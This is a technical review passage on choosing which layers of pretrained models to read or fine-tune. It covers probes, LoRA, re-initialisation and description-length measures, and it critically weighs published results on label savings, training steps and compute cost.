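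On four of the seven datasets, a head using three layers of the frozen model beat a last-layer head on the fine-tuned model, by 5.6 points on SUN397. Fine-tuning even lowered the last-layer score on dogs and scenes. Leaving the pretrained weights unchanged would have kept the original score, so the training procedure must have caused the drop. Batra and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for every dataset, and better settings might have prevented it.

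They also tried adding a term called GeoReg to the training loss. It penalises features whose variance is concentrated in a few directions and categories whose centres lie close together or nearly on a line. With three layers and fine-tuning, it raised the average from 82.0% to 82.4%. The main evidence for it is a test in which BERT learned to predict the emoji in tweets. Without GeoReg, validation accuracy began to fall after about 10,000 updates, whether the head used one layer or several. The team attributes this to the features collapsing into a few directions, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same curve, and keeping the best checkpoint would avoid most of the drop.

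### Cutting off the top layers

A user could also delete the layers above the best one and fine-tune the rest. Pinto (2025), in *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, tried this with five pretrained models of molecules, two of which are transformers. The 22 tasks were to predict properties of drugs, such as how well the gut absorbs them or whether they harm the liver. For each layer, Pinto removed everything above it, added a small head with one hidden layer, and trained the remaining layers and the head together.

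With fine-tuning, the best intermediate layer beat the complete network in 71% of the 110 combinations of model and task, and the average improvement was 8.5%. With frozen models, the figures were 81% and 5.4%. The improvements are relative, so a rise in score from 0.400 to 0.434 counts as 8.5%. Taken at face value, the larger average improvement suggests that fine-tuning makes the choice of layer more important.

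However, these appear to be oracle gains. Pinto used validation data to decide when to stop each training run, but compared the last layer with whichever intermediate layer had the best test score. The five models have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If all the layers in each model were equally good, some intermediate layer would beat the last one by chance in about 84% of combinations. The observed rates of 71% and 81% are lower, so the last layer won somewhat more often than chance would predict.

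Luck could also produce large average gains, because many of the datasets are small. The biggest average improvement, 33.8%, was in predicting how long a drug stays in the body. That dataset has 667 molecules, and Pinto scored the predictions by rank correlation. If a fifth of the molecules were in the test set, each score would have a standard error of up to 0.09. If a model had 12 equally good layers whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best one would then score about 0.10 higher than the last on average. That would look like a 25% improvement if the last layer scored 0.40.

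Pinto fine-tuned each model only once, and fine-tuning adds randomness that a frozen model doesn't have. This randomness alone might explain why the average gain rose from 5.4% to 8.5%. Shorter networks also have fewer weights and may overfit less on a few hundred molecules, so even a real gain wouldn't show that the deleted layers had discarded something useful.

Pinto's more practical suggestion is to use the frozen model to find the best layer, then fine-tune only up to that layer. The correlation between frozen and fine-tuned scores across a model's layers had a median of 0.60 and a mean of 0.41. Correlations over four or five layers are very noisy, but the typical value is high enough to justify testing the idea. A fair test would choose the layer by its frozen score on validation data, then compare the shortened network with the complete one on new molecules.

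### When probe scores predict the value of pretrained layers

Probe scores from frozen layers were a much less reliable guide to fine-tuning in BERT. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared each pretrained layer's probe score with how much the layer contributes to fine-tuning.

They used partial re-initialisation on the 12-layer BERT, keeping the pretrained weights in the first k layers, replacing those in all later layers with random numbers, and fine-tuning the whole network. With k = 12 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with k = 0 only the word embeddings are pretrained. Re-initialising layers, unlike deleting them, keeps the network's size and structure the same in every run. Because each block adds its output to the stream, the network can also learn to ignore a random layer that doesn't help. The purpose was only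 to measure what the pretrained weights contribute, whereas other researchers re-initialise the top layers to speed up training.

They tested three tasks:

- deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- deciding whether a sentence answers a given question
- deciding whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable

For each task they fine-tuned on random samples of 500 and 5,000 examples, and for the first two also on 50,000.

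With plenty of examples, the early layers contributed most. Keeping the first few pretrained layers and re-initialising the rest gave large gains over a network with no pretrained layers. Yet linear probes on the first six layers performed close to chance on all three tasks, so choosing which pretrained layers to keep by probe score would have discarded the most valuable ones.

With 500 examples, the middle and later layers mattered more, and the results followed the probe scores much more closely. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that with a large dataset the network can learn a replacement for its later layers, while with a small one it relies on its pretrained processing. They also suggest that fine-tuning falls between probing and training from scratch, and that where it falls depends on the amount of data.

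The mismatch arises because a probe uses a layer's output, whereas fine-tuning starts from the layer's weights and can build new computations on top of them. In the earlier example, the layer holds b × s and s, where b is the clickbait label and s is an unrelated sign. A linear probe on this layer does no better than chance, but if the next block learns to multiply the two entries during fine-tuning, the network recovers the label perfectly. Learning the multiplication takes examples, so a probe score can be a fair guide to a layer's value for fine-tuning when there are few labels but a poor one when there are many.

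The probes may have been weak. Even an average of fixed word vectors usually predicts the tone of a film review well above chance, and BERT's early layers still contain most of the information about word identity. Scores near chance in six layers therefore suggest that the probes needed more training. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00002, and a head trained alone at that rate would learn very slowly. Better probes might have shown a smaller mismatch in the early layers, but no single ranking of the layers could have been right for every amount of data, because each layer's value changed with the number of examples.

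The layers that helped most also varied by task. In a second experiment, with 5,000 examples per task, the team re-initialised either three neighbouring layers or all the layers except those three. Almost all of the benefit came from the first four layers when matching questions with answers. Re-initialising the middle layers was especially harmful for film reviews, while the benefit was spread more evenly across layers for grammatical acceptability.

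A third experiment tested whether pretrained weights help simply because they are better starting values than random ones. The team kept all 12 layers but shuffled their order before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled networks did little better than a randomly initialised one, so most of the benefit of pretraining depends on each layer receiving the kind of input it was trained on.

A peak in probe accuracy at layer 19 of a language model supports using that layer's features while the model is frozen, but it doesn't imply that fine-tuning can do without the other layers.

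### Where to update and where to read

Users often fine-tune large language models by training only a small number of weights. The most common method, LoRA, freezes each pretrained matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. Users can apply LoRA to every layer or only to some.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and in Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning changed the weights most near the output. In the 13-billion-weight OLMo2, the last layer changed about twice as much as the early layers. This might suggest that the last layers are the ones to train.

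Their next experiment showed the opposite. They divided the layers into five equal groups, applied LoRA to some of the groups, and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The table compares updating every layer with updating only the best choice of groups.

| Model | All layers | Best groups | Accuracy with the best groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 28% | second | 37.5% |
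| OLMo2 13B | 27% | second to fourth | 30% |
| OLMo2 32B | 29% | second and third | 32% |

Updating only the first group of layers gave 22% on the 13B model. On the 1B model, updating only the last group gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for updating all layers. The paper calls the second group "upper-middle", but it also calls the first group the bottom one, which would put the second between 20% and 40% of the way up.

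The two 3-point gains are weak evidence, because they come from the best of several settings and GSM8K has only about 1,300 test problems. The 9.5-point gain is too large to explain that way. But Zhao and colleagues kept the total number of trained weights roughly constant, so a method that updates one group can give each of its layers more trainable weights than one that updates the whole network, which may account for part of the gain.

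Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B in *DiaBlo*. Their method, also called DiaBlo, divides a weight matrix into a grid of equal blocks and trains only those on the diagonal. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for example, it might train 64 blocks of 64 by 64 weights, or one weight in 64. They updated one quarter of the layers at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Layers updated | Accuracy |
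|---|---|
| 1–8 (lowest) | 60.7% |
| 9–16 | 58.9% |
| 17–24 | 40.5% |
| 25–32 (highest) | 31.6% |

In another experiment in the paper, DiaBlo reached 67.7% without this restriction, so in this study no single quarter was as good as the whole network. The two studies' results also differ for the lowest layers, which were the best to update in Llama 3 and among the worst in OLMo2. The layer groups don't match exactly, and the models and methods differ too, any of which could explain the discrepancy. In both studies, updating only the layers near the output worked badly on maths problems.

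It would be a mistake to conclude that a classifier should therefore read the lower layers. In both studies, the model still produced its answers from the last layer. Let G stand for all the blocks after layer k, so that h(L) = G(h(k)). Reading layer k works well if

W h(k)

separates the labels for some matrix W. Updating block k adds a change δ to its output, and works well if

G(h(k) + δ)

leads to the right answer. The first depends only on the blocks up to k. The second also depends on what the later blocks can do with the change. An update to layer 4 of Llama 3 8B has 28 more blocks to act on it, whereas an update to layer 30 has two. Later tokens can also draw on the changed vectors through attention in all of those 28 blocks.

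Updating layer 4 can therefore help even if features taken directly from it work poorly. The same was true of the early BERT layers that Tamkin and colleagues studied, which had poor probe scores but valuable weights. Yuan and colleagues improved the model's answers by multiplying an intermediate layer's vectors by five, but again only because the remaining blocks processed the result.

The low score for the highest quarter is equally hard to interpret. The features that the maths problems need may have become harder to use by layer 24, or eight blocks may be too few to learn a new way of solving the problems. The task also matters, because solving a maths problem means generating many tokens in sequence, while detecting clickbait requires a single label, and a small change near the top may be enough for that.

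### When fine-tuning damages features

Fine-tuning can also make good features worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The new head usually starts with random or zero weights, and its early errors also change the pretrained weights below it. This alters the features of inputs like the training examples but may leave the features of other inputs unchanged. The head then adapts to the altered features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

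A model with three weights is enough to show this. It computes one feature from two input numbers and multiplies it by a head weight v:

prediction = v (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose that pretraining has produced ideal features, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and that the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The head starts at v = 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. For the loss ½(vb₁ − 1)², the gradients are

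- for v: (vb₁ − 1) b₁
- for b₁: (vb₁ − 1) v
- for b₂: 0

The gradient for b₂ is zero because x₂ is zero in the training example. If training takes very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1. Solving these two equations gives b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79.

| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
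| Train everything from the start | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Train the head, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three methods fit the training example perfectly, but full fine-tuning gets the new input wrong because it changed both v and b₁ to fit the example and left b₂ the same. Training the head first avoids this, because the error is already zero when the other weights become trainable, so the features don't change.

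Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image models on ten datasets whose test images differ from the training images. Compared with training only a last-layer head, full fine-tuning was about 2% more accurate on images like the training ones and 7% less accurate on the others. Training the head first and then the whole network beat plain fine-tuning by 1% on the similar images and 10% on the different ones. Fine-tuning does this damage when the pretrained features are good and the test images differ greatly from the training images, so it is still worth the risk when the features are poor.

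This doesn't directly explain why fine-tuning lowered Batra and colleagues' scores on dogs and scenes, because their test images came from the same collections as the training images. It matters more for Odonnat and colleagues' results. In their fine-tuning control, they trained and tested the model on images with the same kind of damage. But in their test of frozen models, where the advantage of intermediate layers grew with the damage, they damaged only the test images. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning is least dependable when test images differ from training images in this way, so a fine-tuned last layer may be a good substitute for an intermediate one only while new inputs resemble the training examples.

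## What is saved in labelled examples and training steps

Full fine-tuning can make up for much of what a frozen last layer lacks, but it needs labelled examples and training steps to do so. Two layers can also reach the same final accuracy even if one needs far more examples or steps than the other. Savings in examples and steps have different causes.

### Measuring how quickly a probe learns

Suppose Alice knows whether each of 1,024 headlines is clickbait, and Bob has only the vectors that a language model produced for them. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 16 at one bit each. Both then train the same probe on those 16 headlines, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. After each batch they retrain the probe on everything sent so far, so the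 message is shorter if the probe learns to predict well from fewer labels.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov compare layers this way in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. With K possible labels and a probe pᵢ trained on the first tᵢ examples, the length of the message in bits is

online code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

The next figures are invented. They give the average number of bits per label in each batch for two layers.

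| Headlines | Layer 19 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1 | 1 |
| 17–64 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 65–256 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 257–1,024 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole message | 280 bits | 340 bits |

Both probes end up at 0.25 bits per label, but the last layer's total is 60 bits higher because its probe needed more headlines to reach that rate.

Voita and Titov also use a second code, in which Alice describes the probe's weights to Bob directly:

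variational code length = KL(β ‖ α) − E[log₂ p(all labels)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that they agree on beforehand, β is the distribution that training produces, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the code length for the weights, which is short for a simple rule. The second is the code length for the labels once Bob has the probe.

They tested the two codes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using about 950,000 words labelled by part of speech. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

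| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 173 | 163 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 85 |
| Layer 2 (last) | 97.3% | 115 | 103 |

Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and layer 2 scored slightly higher with a different random start for the probe. The difference in code length is clearer. Layer 2's online code is 20% longer than layer 1's, and the two layers' code lengths stayed well separated over five random starts.

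Code length also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In a second set of tests, Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code became 53% longer. A probe could still predict parts of speech from the random network, but it needed much more data.

Voita and Titov conclude that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks in this second set, but this is true only of the variational code. By the online code, the one that rewards learning from few examples, layer 2 is very slightly better at classifying names and at classifying the relation between two nouns. It also has higher accuracy on both tasks.

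### Counting the examples needed to reach a target

A total code length is hard to compare across studies because it keeps growing as the dataset grows, even after the probe has stopped improving. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, fix a target instead. Let L(n) be the average loss on new examples of a probe trained on n examples, and let ε be the loss that a user would accept. They define

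ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = Σₙ max(L(n) − ε, 0)

The sum runs over all n from 1 upwards, but it stops growing once the probe reaches the target, so further examples don't change it. In the invented example with a target of 0.25 bits, layer 19 has a sample complexity of 64 headlines and a surplus description length of 24 bits. The last layer has a sample complexity of 256 headlines and a surplus description length of 84 bits.

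Whitney and colleagues applied both measures to the same part-of-speech task in ELMo, with a target loss of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct tag.

| ELMo layer | Examples to reach the target | Surplus description length |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | more than 474,838 | more than 40,883 |
| Layer 1 | 237,967 | 2,765 |
| Layer 2 (last) | 474,838 | 7,070 |

Layer 1 apparently needs half as many labels as the last layer. The ratio is almost exactly two, probably because the team tested only a limited set of dataset sizes, each about double the one before. Layer 2 may have reached the target anywhere between the last two sizes, so the true saving could be much smaller than half, or somewhat larger. The surplus description length also favours layer 1, and it depends less on which sizes the team tested.

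The ranking changes when there are few labels. With only 461 examples, the embeddings had the shortest code of the three, but with more data they were by far the worst. An experiment on handwritten digits showed an even clearer reversal. With 60 examples, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits gave a lower loss (0.70) than features from a network trained to classify photographs (0.88). With about 32,000 examples, the reconstruction features had a loss of 0.13, worse than the raw pixels, while the photograph features had a loss of 0.05.

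So the layer that performs best with thousands of labels may not be the best one for 32 headlines, and vice versa. ELMo isn't a transformer and has only two layers above its embeddings, so its results are weak evidence of how many labels layer 19 of Llama 3 8B would save.

### The price of reading more layers

A head that reads several layers has more to work with, but also more weights to estimate. In ordinary linear regression, the error from estimating the weights is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. A simple model of a probe's error on new texts is then

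error = floor + effective dimension / n

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The effective dimension is smaller than the number of features when a penalty holds some of the weights back. For the ridge regression described earlier, with uncorrelated features of typical size sⱼ and penalty λ, it is the sum of the shares that the features keep:

effective dimension = Σⱼ n sⱼ² / (n sⱼ² + λ)

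In an invented example, one layer has a floor of 0.10 and an effective dimension of 50, while four layers together have a floor of 0.06 and an effective dimension of 150. The dimension triples instead of quadrupling because the layers share some of their features.

| Labelled texts | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.360 |
| 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.210 |
| 2,500 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
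| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.075 |

The single layer has the lower error until n = 2,500, where the 0.04 difference in floors equals the 100/n difference in estimation error. Which method needs fewer texts therefore depends on the target error. Reaching 0.15 takes 1,000 texts with the single layer and 1,667 with the four layers. Reaching 0.11 takes 5,000 with the single layer, whose error never falls below 0.10, and 3,000 with the four layers.

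The formula isn't useful when n is close to or below the effective dimension, so it can't give a figure for 32 headlines. It also treats the extra layers as only making estimation harder, though they may not. If one of the four layers encodes the label strongly and simply, the head can rely on that feature and may need fewer examples. The gain from adding layers would then be largest with few labels and shrink as labels accumulate, whereas a gain from a lower error floor grows with more labels.

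### Learning curves at matched numbers of labels

Researchers have published few learning curves that compare layers in current language models. The best-controlled comparison, *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), uses RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer masked language model from 2019. Every method received the same labelled examples from 11 English datasets, mostly on sentiment or topic. The 12-layer probe is a logistic regression on features from the upper half of the network, compressed to 6,144 numbers. LoRA and full fine-tuning trained for about 768 updates regardless of the number of labels, so any gain from adding labels does not come from extra training steps.

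| Method | 512 labels | 2,048 labels | 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer probe | 87.2 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| 12-layer probe | 89.7 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| LoRA | 93.4 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |

The 12-layer probe does slightly better with 512 labels than the last-layer probe with 2,048. Reading more layers therefore saved nearly three quarters of the labels, or somewhat less, because the middle column leaves out one of the easier datasets. The gain shrinks from 2.5 points at 512 labels to 1.7 at 8,192. One would expect this if the extra layers make the label easier to learn, instead of only lowering the error that remains with unlimited labels. But some of the gain may come from pooling, since the 12-layer probe reads both the summary token and the average of all tokens at each layer.

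Fine-tuning saved far more labels. With 512 training labels, it beat the 12-layer probe trained on 8,192. Every method also had up to 1,024 labelled examples for choosing its settings, so the totals were roughly 1,500 and 9,200, a sixfold saving. With only 64 training labels, full fine-tuning averaged 87.8% and the last-layer probe 77.3%. Contrary to the common expectation, a frozen probe was not the safer choice with few labels here, at least when fine-tuning had a large validation set to guide it.

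Extra layers helped much less on six further datasets that Uddin and colleagues set aside while developing their method. Reading 12 layers instead of one raised accuracy only from 63.0% to 63.5% with 512 labels, and from 69.5% to 70.3% with 8,192. Judging by how fast the last-layer probe improved with more data, it would need about a quarter more labels to gain half a point. Five of the six datasets have between 5 and 14 categories, so 512 labels provide fairly few examples of each.

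The same study also added a blank to the input for the model to fill in, as in "It was ___.", and trained the probe on the last layer's vector at the blank. With 512 labels on the 11 datasets, this scored 90.1%, slightly more than using 12 layers of the plain text. The last layer specialises in predicting words, so a probe may extract the label from it more easily when the label is close to the word that belongs in the blank. A user who wants to save labels should probably try this before adding layers.

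Combining 16 such templates with 12 layers gave 92.5% on the 11 datasets. On the six others it reproduced the crossing in the invented example:

| Probe on the six other datasets | 512 labels | 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One template, last layer | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 16 templates, 12 layers | 67.4 | 72.2 |

The larger probe lost 1.5 points with few labels and gained 0.2 with many.

Uddin and colleagues also tested 16 examples per label, as in the clickbait example, with only 16 more per label for choosing settings. Their method uses many templates and many layers of a frozen RoBERTa, computes 113 candidate heads by formula and selects among them. It averaged 90.0% on the 11 datasets, against 84.7% for full fine-tuning and 86.2% for LoRA. But full fine-tuning with just one template and the model's ordinary output reached 90.5%. This suggests that most of the frozen method's lead over ordinary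 fine-tuning came from the templates, not from the intermediate layers.

### Curves for newer models

Ulanovski and colleagues plotted learning curves for their graph-based heads on Pythia 410M, using 1 to 1,024 examples per label. On three tasks that sort requests by topic or intent, the graph heads beat both the last layer and the best single layer with 8 or more examples per label. On Emotion, they needed 32 per label to do so. One of the three tasks has 77 labels, so 8 per label still means 616 examples in total. On that task, graph heads trained with 32 examples per label beat depth-wise attention, which also mixes all the layers and was trained on the full dataset.

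These curves come from single runs. The last-layer and best-layer baselines have only a linear classifier, so the curves, like the full-data results, can't separate the benefit of more layers from the benefit of a better head.

The same paper compares the graph heads with LoRA, but only on the full training sets. The frozen model with a graph head scored higher than LoRA in most cases. But on Emotion with Llama 3 8B, LoRA reached 92.0% and the better graph head 73.4%, which suggests that fine-tuning created or exposed features that these heads didn't get from the frozen layers. Some of LoRA's lower scores look like training failures. On the task with 77 labels, LoRA scored 56.8% with Gemma 2 2B, while a linear classifier on the frozen last layer scored 62.2%, even though LoRA starts training from that same layer.

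Other recent work varies the number of labels or the layer, but not both. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on 90 to 900 examples in six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that the probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one rose from 0.82 with 90 examples to 0.91 with 450 and 0.93 with 900. The signal is easy to learn, but these results don't compare layers, so they don't show whether another layer would have needed fewer examples.

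*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares layers using a few labelled examples from a distribution that differs from the training data. The best intermediate layer generally beat the last layer across six datasets. This comparison uses the highest accuracy over all the layers, so luck may inflate the intermediate layer's advantage.

No study seems to have compared a last-layer head, an intermediate-layer head, a multi-layer head and LoRA at the same numbers of labels in a model like Llama 3 8B. For now, the estimate of a fourfold saving rests on one older model and on datasets that shaped the design of the study behind it.

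### Why a head can learn slowly from good features

The number of updates depends on the scale of the features as well as on what they contain. Take a linear head trained by gradient descent to minimise half the squared error, and suppose the features are uncorrelated. If feature j has variance vⱼ and the learning rate is η, each update multiplies the remaining error in that feature's weight by

1 − η vⱼ

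The learning rate has to stay below 2 divided by the largest variance, or the error in that direction grows instead of shrinking. With η = 1 / v_max, the feature with the largest variance is learned in a single step. The error for the feature with the smallest variance shrinks by a factor of only 1 − 1/κ, where κ = v_max / v_min is the condition number. Cutting that error 100-fold takes

steps = log 100 / −log(1 − 1/κ)

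| Condition number κ | Steps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 |
| 100 | about 460 |
| 10,000 | about 46,000 |

In the earlier example of harmful rescaling, the last layer held (100a, 0.01b), where b was the clickbait label and a was an unrelated number. The condition number is 100 million, so learning b from this layer would take about 460 million steps, even though b is perfectly linearly accessible. Learning b from the middle layer, which held (a, b), would take one step. If the label had been a, the head would have learned it immediately from either layer. A high condition number therefore slows training only when the useful feature is weak.

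Standardising the features removes differences in variance, but not correlations. Two standardised features with correlation ρ have a condition number of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). That is 19 when the correlation is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.98, so a head that relies on the small difference between two nearly identical features still learns slowly. Neighbouring layers are often very similar, so a head that uses several of them may be slowed by this more than a head that uses one.

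Adaptive optimisers help in a different way. Adam, the most common one, divides the averaged gradient for each weight by that gradient's recent typical size, so shrinking a feature 100-fold does not shrink the updates to its weight. The weight still has to grow 100 times larger to have the same effect, so learning takes about 100 times as many steps, compared with 10,000 times as many for plain gradient descent. Adam does little about correlations between features because it rescales each weight separately.

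Batra and colleagues give conditioning as one reason why LOES favours layers with evenly spread variance. In CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they found the most even spread in the middle layers. This is consistent with heads training faster on middle layers, but the spread doesn't directly measure how many updates a head on each layer needs.

Ridge regression has an exact formula for its weights, so it doesn't need gradient descent and a badly scaled layer adds no training steps, though the penalty can still suppress the weak features. When a gradient-trained probe does worse on the last layer after a fixed number of updates, fitting a ridge regression with a small penalty to the same features is a quick way to check whether slow training is the cause.

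### Re-initialising the top of BERT

The clearest evidence on training steps comes from full fine-tuning. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) suspected that BERT's top layers are too specialised to be a good starting point. They replaced the weights in the top one to six blocks of the 24-layer BERT with small random numbers, reset the pooler (a small extra layer that processes the summary token before it reaches the head), and then fine-tuned the whole network as usual.

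Each small task had 1,000 training examples. The usual three passes through the data come to only 96 updates. The team compared this with training for 200 to 3,200 updates, keeping whichever number worked best on validation data. Each score is an average over 20 runs.

| Task | Standard, 96 updates | Re-initialised, 96 updates | Standard, longer | Re-initialised, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
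| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 84.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 89.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

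After 96 updates, re-initialising the top layers improves MNLI by 14.2 points, but with longer training the improvement is 1.3 points. The average improvement over the seven tasks falls from 4.3 points to 0.7. The pretrained top layers therefore mainly slowed fine-tuning, and longer training removed most of the disadvantage of keeping them.

On MNLI, re-initialisation reached 66.4% in 96 updates, while standard fine-tuning needed at least 200, and possibly many more, to reach 67.5%. The differences that remain after longer training on MNLI and MRPC are too large for random variation between the 20 runs to explain. Re-initialisation may have a lasting benefit, or 3,200 updates may still have been too few for the standard network to catch up.

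Re-initialisation changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that the top layers' features were the problem:

- Resetting only the pooler already helped, so part of the gain has nothing to do with the 24 blocks.
- A block with small random weights makes a fairly modest change to the residual stream. With one or two such blocks, the head starts out reading something close to an intermediate layer.
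- The new blocks' weights moved less during fine-tuning than the pretrained ones would have. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of a better starting point.
- Runs became more consistent. On MNLI, the standard deviation after 96 updates fell from 4.2 points to 0.6.

If the head learns faster because it starts with features from block 20 instead of block 24, then re-initialising the upper blocks is partly a way to use an intermediate layer's features while keeping the capacity of the layers above it. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by deleting those blocks instead of re-initialising them.

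Re-initialisation also required tuning the number of blocks to reset, which the team chose separately for each task by average validation score. The scores in the table come from separate test data, so this choice doesn't inflate them the way an oracle gain would. The best number varied between tasks, and resetting too many blocks made results worse, so a user would need to try several settings. Trying all six settings once takes 576 updates, more than some of the longer training runs that would make re-initialisation largely unnecessary.

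The effect was weaker in other models of the period. On RTE, a small textual entailment dataset, re-initialisation raised RoBERTa's average from 78.2% to 83.5%, mostly by preventing failed runs, but lowered ELECTRA's from 87.1% to 86.1% and BART's from 84.1% to 83.5%. All these models have well under a billion weights. Tamkin and colleagues found that how much the pretrained upper layers contribute also depends on the amount of data.

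### When a lack of updates looks like a lack of labels

An experiment that fixes the number of passes through the data makes fewer updates when the dataset is smaller, so its results don't separate savings in labelled examples from savings in training steps. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' results on STS-B, three passes through the full dataset of about 5,800 examples take about 540 updates.

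| STS-B training | Examples | Updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes, reduced dataset | 1,000 | 96 | 84.7 |
| Longer, reduced dataset | 1,000 | 200 to 3,200 | 88.0 |
| Three passes, full dataset | about 5,800 | about 540 | 89.0 |

Training on the full dataset instead of 1,000 examples adds 4.3 points, but training longer on the same 1,000 examples recovers 3.3 of them. Longer training recovers only about a third of the gap on MRPC and about a sixth on CoLA, so the extra labels matter more on those two tasks.

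The optimiser can cause similar confusion. Adam's running averages start at zero, and the standard version corrects for this. The version that BERT's developers released leaves out the correction, which multiplies the size of each update by

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

after t updates. The factor is about 6.5 at the tenth update, 3.2 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth, so a small dataset spends its entire training with updates that are too large. On RTE, 48% of runs without the correction ended near chance. Someone who compared layers under these conditions could easily blame the last layer for a fault in the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected version in their re-initialisation experiments.

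### What an update costs

A forward pass runs a text through the model once. Computing how every weight should change takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so full fine-tuning takes the compute of about three forward passes each time it uses a text. LoRA carries the error signal back through the network but skips most of the weight calculations, so it takes the compute of about two. A head on a frozen model needs only one forward pass per text in total, because training can reuse the stored features.

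These rough estimates are for three epochs over 1,000 headlines with Llama 3 8B. They are measured in complete forward passes and exclude the head's compute.

| Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Head on layer 19, model cut off above it | 600 |
| Head on the last layer | 1,000 |
| Head on all 32 layers | 1,000 |
| LoRA in every layer | 6,000 |
| Full fine-tuning of the first 19 layers | 5,300 |
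| Full fine-tuning | 9,000 |

Reading an intermediate layer saves computation only if the layers above it don't run. Pinto removed those layers from the molecular models, which made them faster to train and to use. If the same model also has to answer the user, as in the chatbots that Meyoyan and Del Corro studied, the upper layers run anyway, so reading an earlier layer saves almost no computation.

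Pooled vectors take little storage. At two bytes per number, the averages from all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B take about 260 kilobytes per text, or 260 megabytes for 1,000 headlines. Storing every token's vector separately multiplies the size per text by the number of tokens, so a 500-token prompt would take 131 megabytes.

Published comparisons often leave out the forward pass. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) found its probes on Llama 3.2 3B much faster than prompting a model, but assumed that the activations were already available. That assumption is reasonable when the model has to process the conversation anyway. Otherwise, the forward pass accounts for almost all the computation a linear probe requires.

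Freezing the model doesn't always save time or storage, either. The method of Uddin and colleagues needs no gradient training, yet on film reviews it took 8.9 minutes to adapt with 512 labels and 19.0 minutes with 8,192. One fine-tuning run took about 2 minutes. The frozen method had to run each text through the model 17 times, once for the plain text and once for each template, and then fit and compare its many heads. It also needs 17 runs to classify each new text, while the fine-tuned model needs one. With 8,192 labels, the frozen method's stored features could take up 7.2 gigabytes per task, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for a complete fine-tuned copy of the model and about 0.003 gigabytes for a LoRA adapter.

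### The price of finding the right layer

With a frozen model, searching over layers adds very little computation because the same forward passes serve every layer. This let Meyoyan and Del Corro try about 100 configurations per dataset. LOES selects layers only once, and the computation this takes grows with the number of layers and sample texts, but not with the length of training.

Searching by fine-tuning takes far more compute. For one of Pinto's transformers, which has 12 layers, fine-tuning a separate shortened network for each of the first 11 layers takes as much compute as 5.5 runs of the full network. If layer 8 is best, each later run uses a third less compute, so it takes 17 runs to make up for the search. Pinto also tried different learning rates and head sizes at every layer, which multiplies the compute the search needs. Choosing the layer with frozen features avoids nearly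 all of this compute, but the resulting ranking of layers agrees only moderately with the ranking from fine-tuning.

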